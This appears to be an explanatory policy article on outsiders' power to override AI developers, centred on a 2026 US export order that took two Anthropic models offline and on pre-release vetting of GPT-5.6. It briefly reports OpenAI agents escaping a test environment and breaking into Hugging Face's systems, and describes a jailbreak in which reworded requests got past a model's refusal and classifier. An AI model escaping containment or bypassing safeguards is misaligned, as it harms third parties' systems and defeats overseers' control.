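# How outsiders can block or reverse an AI developer's decision

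## What it means to override an AI developer

An AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models. Its managers ordinarily decide whether to train a model, when to release it and what customers may do with it. An override is a binding act by someone outside the company's management that blocks, changes or reverses one of those decisions.

Overrides come in several legal forms. A veto stops a decision before it takes effect. A recall is an order to withdraw a model that people already use. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a court can issue a preliminary one before it decides the case. Under a licensing rule, a company may not develop, release or export a model until a public authority gives permission.

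Few of these powers come from laws about AI. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None of the forty fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again. Perez also had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly eighty percent of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. These figures cover stops by anyone, including the developer, so they are limited evidence about outsiders, but they do suggest that legal authority alone would not be enough.

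### Insight and binding power

Today, outsiders can mostly just learn what an AI company is doing and tell others about it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argues that these are held by different parties with nothing connecting them. It says that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. That still seems right for auditors and independent researchers. It was a little too strong for governments by the time the paper was published in October 2026, since a US order in June had led Anthropic to take two models offline.

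*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. That would be a large improvement on current practice, in which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. But audits "produce reports, not licenses" (*AI Deployment Authorisation*, 2026), so a company could still launch after an unfavourable report, even from an auditor with perfect access.

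Outsiders may have little insight into a developer's conduct, let alone power over it, as the inquiry into OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 shows. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Without those limits, the researchers would have learned more, but they would still have had no power to make OpenAI change anything.

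A regulator can have the legal power to demand information from an AI developer without the power to override its decisions. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but it can't use this power to change the provider's decisions about the model. Article 93 covers those decisions by letting the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, though the force of a request depends on what follows a refusal. American state law is almost entirely limited to disclosure. In spring 2026, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that California and New York both require developers of the most advanced models to disclose the models' capabilities, but that neither state's law empowers a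 regulator to halt a deployment.

Insight is still useful. A regulator needs information to have grounds to act, and an embarrassing report sometimes leads a company to change course, though the company then makes the change itself. Cases are harder to classify when a company complies with a request it could lawfully refuse. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the US government's request, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. Strictly speaking, this was not an override, though the difference may have looked small from inside the company.

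### Who counts as an outsider

Governments, regulators and courts are outsiders. The holder of a golden share, a special share that carries a veto over specified company decisions, is also outside management, despite being a shareholder. A company's own safety team is not an outsider, even if its head can block a launch, because the chief executive can usually replace that person.

Trustees and nonprofit directors are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic both give power to mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors do not choose and who can put the company's stated mission ahead of investors' wishes. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes them as both "agents without principals" and "in-house" guardians. Both descriptions are fair. Guardians draw their power from the company's own legal structure,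 and some of them help run the company they are supposed to check.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI's business, and Fried and Reiter report that it has appointed all but one of its own directors to that board. If the Foundation vetoed a decision by the company's board, almost the same people would be on both sides. Anthropic's guardians are the trustees of a separate trust that appoints directors to the company's board, but a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust. Guardians can reasonably be counted as outsiders if management cannot dismiss them or tell them how to vote. By that test, they are outsiders when they act as trustees or as the nonprofit, though less clearly so where they also sit on the company's board or where investors can end their role.

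### Which decisions, and when

Five kinds of decision matter most: whether to train a model, whether to use it inside the company, whether to release it, what limits to place on its use, and how to structure the company, including who controls it. An outsider can intervene before a decision takes effect, while the company is carrying it out, or afterwards. The table gives one possible form of each override, whether or not anyone has used it.

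| Decision | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An authority refuses a licence for the training run | A court halts the run partway | A regulator orders the company to delete the model |
| Internal use | A regulator withholds approval | A regulator cuts the model's access to company systems | A regulator orders the company to retire the model |
| Release | A trustee vetoes the launch | An authority holds a staged release, which widens access step by step, at its first small group | An authority recalls the model |
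| Limits on use | A special shareholder vetoes a change in the rules | A court suspends the new rules while it hears the case | A court makes the company restore the old rules |
| Company structure | A state attorney general refuses consent | A court freezes a half-finished deal | A court unwinds the deal |

Internal use is the easiest of the five to overlook. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, and can have permission to change code or start training runs. Internal use also lacks the outside users, journalists and competitors who notice problems after a public launch. Laws in California and New York cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and a bill before the US Congress would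 let regulators enforce its rules only once a company releases a system externally. An outsider with a firm veto over release may therefore have no say over months of earlier internal use, and no way of knowing about it.

Outsiders can require a developer to get separate permission for each step in building and releasing a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers rules that would require approval for training a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make it up) and selling access to it over the internet. The argument for acting early is that late overrides tend to be partial. Engineers keep what they learned from building a model after it is deleted, and the code an internal system wrote stays in place after the system is retired.

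In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (March 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues make the most direct argument for writing vetoes into such steps. They argue that AI research keeps flowing into military use, even though researchers know and document the risks, because ethics statements and impact assessments are separate from institutions' decisions. A veto, they argue, works at decision points, such as accepting a military grant, licensing a system or signing a partnership, and must be binding, with material and automatic consequences for anyone who ignores it. They would restrict transfer and deployment but leave inquiry and publication free.

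They also offer a small model of how responsibility decreases along a chain of $n$ actors. If each further actor coordinates with probability $\alpha$, the enforceable share of responsibility is $\rho(n)=\alpha^{n-1}/n$. With their default values, six actors and $\alpha=0.95$, the share is about 13 percent. They assume that it is 100 percent with a veto, so the model restates their argument and cannot count as evidence for it.

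The evidence comes from other fields and is uneven. Research ethics boards are the clearest example. A scientist whose institution takes US federal money cannot begin a study on human subjects without the board's approval, though the board has no say over what others do with the published results. Export controls also apply in advance, since a company needs a government licence to send listed technology abroad, and a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison. The nuclear case is weaker than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with holding the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, against forecasts of twenty to thirty or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, has excellent insight into what states are doing but, as they concede, cannot impose sanctions. It refers violations to the UN Security Council,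 which has the binding power, but a permanent member can shield an ally there.

None of these precedents involves an AI company, and the vetoes in the paper would mostly belong to universities, funders and the communities that military AI harms. The point about timing still seems to apply to AI developers. Ethics boards and export licences control things while they are still in one place, and whether that is true of an AI model depends on how its developer released it.

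### Weights, hosted access and open weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the company keeps the file on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can then refuse a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off. With open weights, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download.

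A developer cannot in practice undo the publication of a model's weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates that as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can never close it again. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself. It lists the powers a developer gives up through open release, which are to gate access, monitor use and roll a release back.

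A recall order relies on those same powers. A regulator addresses the order to the developer, but even a willing developer cannot fully obey if it cannot retrieve the copies. The order may still end the company's hosted service and block the next version, but people can keep using an open-weight model after its developer is banned. Supporters of openness see this as a benefit because users do not depend on a single point of failure.

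The largest open models need so much computing power and skill to run that Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them, so an order to data centres might still reach many users. Hosted models, on the other hand, are harder to recall than they seem. If a thief copies the weights, nobody can recall them, just as nobody can recall published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also estimated in February that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so withdrawing a hosted model may keep its abilities out of circulation for only some months.

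### Five questions to ask of any override

1. Who holds the power, and under what authority? The source may be a statute, a contract, a company's charter or a court's general powers, and an order without a sound legal basis may not survive a challenge.
2. What triggers it? Sahoo and colleagues want thresholds fixed in advance, to prevent abuse. Even a clear trigger needs somebody willing to act on it. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, a man lay caught in an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed.
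3. How long does it take from trigger to effect? The veto committee that Sahoo and colleagues sketch would have thirty days to deliberate. That may be tolerable for a licence application, but it is hopeless once people have begun downloading a file.
4. What happens if the company refuses? Penalties matter here, and so does the ability to go around the company, for instance to whoever runs its servers. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact".
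5. Who can lift or overturn it? In 2021 the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's announced, over the objections of its owner Unilever, that their Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Fried and Reiter describe how Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee what it needed to sell there in perpetuity.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield runs a model on its own servers and offers it to the public. A statute allows the national product-safety agency to suspend any online service that seriously endangers life. On Monday morning, a university laboratory shows the agency that the model will teach a novice to tamper with insulin pumps. The agency's engineers confirm this by noon on Friday, and the director then signs an order giving Larkfield 24 hours to suspend the service.

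The statute lets the agency order a shutdown when life is in danger. The shutdown comes a little over five days after the laboratory's warning, and most of that time is spent on checking. If Larkfield refuses, the agency can fine it for each day of delay and ask a court to make the data centre disconnect the servers. The court order is probably the stronger threat, since a rich company might pay the fines and carry on. The agency can lift the shutdown order once Larkfield has fixed the fault, and a court can overturn it if the evidence was poor.

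If Larkfield had published the model's weights on Wednesday, the order on Friday would be just as lawful, and Larkfield would still obey it in full on Saturday. But everyone who had downloaded the weights by then could keep running the model.

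## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model (one of the most advanced models).

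Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Mythos 5 has lighter safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and stop the model from answering when a user appears to be asking for help with a cyberattack.

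### Five hours to shut down, eighteen days to reverse

Most of the times below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which draws on sources from both sides. All times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches both models |
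| June 11 | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again |
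| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |

According to Axios's source at Anthropic, the 90-minute deadline dates from the phone call, more than four hours before the letter came. It ran out at about 2:30 pm with both models still running. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter, but the letter, which alone had legal force, allowed no time.

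Anthropic cut off users about four hours and forty minutes after the letter, nine hours after the phone call, and roughly a day after Amazon's warning. Reversal was much slower. Commerce let the first users back after fourteen days and lifted the controls after eighteen.

AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about access for the other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign. The licence requirement had gone, but officials evidently kept some say over who could use the model.

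### Why everyone lost access

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required a licence before the models went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad. An American in the United States could therefore have kept using Fable 5 without breaching the order.

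Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that customers sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality. A cheap commercial service can disguise a user's location, and location would not establish nationality anyway. The letter took effect immediately, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, so Anthropic could not keep the service running while it built a nationality check.

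The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) warned that this kind of control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The government seems to have intended the worldwide shutdown. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of a call that evening between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei said the order meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the account is right, Commerce used a rule about foreigners to get a complete withdrawal, which export law gives it no direct power to order.

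The partial permission of June 26 avoided the nationality problem by approving named organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's second letter included a list of approved entities and allowed their foreign staff to use Mythos 5 too. Anthropic could apply that rule because it knew who its business customers were. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because Commerce could vet a short list of its users, while Fable 5 was open to hundreds of millions of people.

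### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the Act through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations.

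BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, often after inviting public comment. It can instead send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately. A letter covering all foreigners worldwide was new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, about particular Chinese customers who might be involved in weapons programmes.

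Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled source code to a visiting Canadian colleague has exported it to Canada under this rule.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on in his letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, as codified, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries.

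Those countries include China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also covered countries outside the group, such as Canada and Britain. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require licences for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The letter also didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

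### Is hosted access an export?

Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its users never receive the weights. So even if the government may control the model itself, it is doubtful that anything has been exported.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself, but a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users. The model's outputs are a harder case. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build such software might arguably count. The broadest target is any access to the running model. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use is an export at all, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners'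 use of American software over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* extends the argument to the meaning of "release." A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable 5 users do not see the model's weights, architecture or code. The essay concludes that if prompting the model is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict access by foreign nationals inside the United States.

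According to the essay, Commerce will probably respond that access does let foreigners obtain part of the technology, through distillation. This involves sending a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

The essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that a computer can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If handing over object code isn't a release even though someone could laboriously extract the source, it is hard to see why answering a prompt should be a release merely because extraction is possible. The analogy looks sound as a reading of the regulations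 but is less convincing as policy, because copying a model's abilities through distillation may be much easier than recovering a program through reverse engineering.

The outputs theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives each output. But Lutnick's letter named the two models but no outputs, and identified no controlled item that the outputs would help build. Mayer Brown adds that, under BIS advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website when the order was issued.

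When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce this power. The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports and re-exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to access a controlled item from another location, where the Secretary determines that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. According to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee.

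Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, told the House that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Gabe Amo, the Democrat managing the debate, said only that the law did not explicitly cover it. Sen. McCormick's office also used the word "explicitly" when it announced the Senate version in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

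This evidence is limited because the House debate was mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips in overseas data centres, and courts tend to be wary of using a later Congress's opinion to interpret an older law. Still, 369 members voted to create a power, and five months later Commerce acted as though it already had that power. The bill also would not have resolved every complaint about the Anthropic order. It would require the Secretary to keep two committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but it does not mention letters to single companies.

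Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he did so on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter's text. A narrower order, limited to foreign employees' access to the weights, would probably have survived in court. But it would have left Fable 5 available to the public, and the government wanted to end that public access.

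### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and runs Anthropic's models on its cloud service. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) while testing Fable 5 and promptly notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it on a call about another subject with White House officials, who encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios adds that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

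David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and still an adviser, gave the administration's version the day after the shutdown. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown a jailbreak that allowed "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his claim that Amodei refused to do either. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that he said had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the control if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

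In a statement published on the night of June 12, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the method essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had tested the safeguards for weeks before launch, with the US government among the testers, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present, so a rule against narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly every launch in the industry.

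Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down before they sent the letter, and that Anthropic left it up. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on the phone from early Friday, while Anthropic's side says the ultimatum came at 1 pm.

Most of the public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It showed the report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents. More than eighty cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

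The government's case has some support, though, because a safeguard did fail. In the longer description that thezvi quotes, Moussouris says that Fable 5 first refused to review the code for security problems, then did much the same work when the researchers reworded the request. Anthropic also disclosed in a later post, but not in its first statement, that Fable 5 had in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

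That comparison shows that nothing dangerous came out in Amazon's tests, but not what a determined attacker could have got out of Fable 5 by the same route. thezvi, who thinks the alarm was absurd, proposes an experiment that would come closer to showing that. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a hole that weaker models could not, and test whether someone using Fable 5 and the reported technique does better than someone using those weaker models. Anthropic has said that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, which implies that the person using Fable 5 would do no better.

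The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about fifty more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut the company off when the government asked.

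### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view is awkward for the department, which had just acted against those safeguards.

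Early in the talks, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. The officials settled for a fix to one technique and a set of promises. Spencer Fane's summary of Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

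Anthropic says it will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and provide staff to help the testers. It will also report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these.

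An order about one jailbreak ended with Anthropic making commitments about models it had not yet released. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this would have happened anyway. But it negotiated the rest while its best products were offline and it was preparing to go public, so it was poorly placed to refuse.

### Checks on the order

The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications along with Commerce, but none of them had to approve the letter to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none for an "is informed" letter (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it came from an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

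Members of Congress could ask questions but had no quick way to compel an answer. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published under the title *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the order, whether Commerce had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard, what would have to happen before Commerce lifted the order, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the process of interagency review and public notice set out in the section of the Act that allows interim controls. Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that the government had so far given no official explanation. The members wanted a reply by June 26, the day Commerce partly relented.

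The only lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, eleven days into the shutdown. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime. Legion said that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*).

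A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. The court never ruled on whether hosted access is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticisms of the order are partly advocacy.

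Anthropic did not sue, although it had lost far more than Legion. thezvi guessed at the time that Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached the merits, but that suing would mostly end the chance of a political settlement and might look like a declaration of war on the White House. Anthropic also needed the government's goodwill for its next model, so a negotiated return within weeks was better for it than a legal victory at some unknown date. Commerce could therefore rely on a doubtful reading of the law with little immediate risk.

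### Speed without published standards

The shutdown was fast because Anthropic ran the models itself and chose to obey, so nobody had to seize servers or track down copies. It was also fast because the government did little publicly visible checking beforehand. Anthropic says it spent the next two weeks reviewing the report and evidence with officials and Amazon.

Stopping first and checking afterwards makes sense if the danger is real, since attackers can do serious damage with a working tool in a week. The harm from a false alarm depends on how quickly someone corrects it, and this correction took eighteen days. Security teams using Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities in their own software also lost access during that time, although Amazon's report had been about Fable 5's safeguards. thezvi cites reports that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British users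 and that the administration refused.

No published rule specifies what would trigger another such order. An unnamed administration official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. That remark offers a rough standard, but it is not precise enough for a developer to test a model against. In his June 30 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

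The order can influence companies that never receive a letter. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, since the June 2 executive order had made testing before release voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

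The lack of standards also makes it impossible to tell whether Commerce treated Anthropic fairly. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the export control. Some observers saw the order as punishment, while officials say they were responding to a uniquely capable model. With a published threshold, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 crossed it and whether its competitors did.

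Few of the critics object to the government having this power at all. thezvi says that the White House needs to be able to demand a takedown when it has good reason, and deserves some deference when it says there is an emergency. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write that process into law.

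Commerce could do part of it alone. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and list them under 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations. Every developer could then see which capabilities would trigger controls before launching a model that had them. The listing would not settle whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

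## Government vetting before release: GPT-5.6 and the US framework

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order meant to let officials examine powerful models before release if the developers consented. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, but OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready after about three weeks, so the company and the government improvised.

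### The executive order of June 2

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may voluntarily ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

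The order places the 30 days before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, although the law firm King & Spalding and many press reports describe them as coming before public release. Public release would come later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. A developer that took part could therefore wait well over a month between handing over a model and selling it to everyone.

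Under section 3(c) of the order, nobody can use that section as the legal basis for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies can still use powers they already have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The export control on Anthropic was therefore compatible with the wording of the order, though hardly with its spirit.

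The president also gave up very little by including the disclaimer. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The White House went further in a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, denying that it was overseeing AI models at all and saying that "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

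### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Information reported both statements. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

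Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly put it more strongly. According to The Decoder, he phoned Altman after OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials. Tom's Hardware describes the call as a warning not to release GPT-5.6 to the public without prior approval from government agencies. Both outlets rely on The Information's reporting, so this is one account of the call. Whether Lutnick asked OpenAI to go slowly or told it to wait for approval matters a great deal to the argument about licensing.

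The preview began on June 26, the day Commerce let the first organisations back onto Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to give 20 partners access, including through Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, does not name them, describing them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording suggests that OpenAI chose the partners and kept officials informed, but Altman had told staff in the memo that the government was approving them. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had less reason to be diplomatic in it.

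OpenAI's own safety rules would apparently have allowed a wider launch. The company judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. But it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as much output. An official had told Axios that the rough standard for review was Mythos's level or above, which made GPT-5.6 an obvious candidate.

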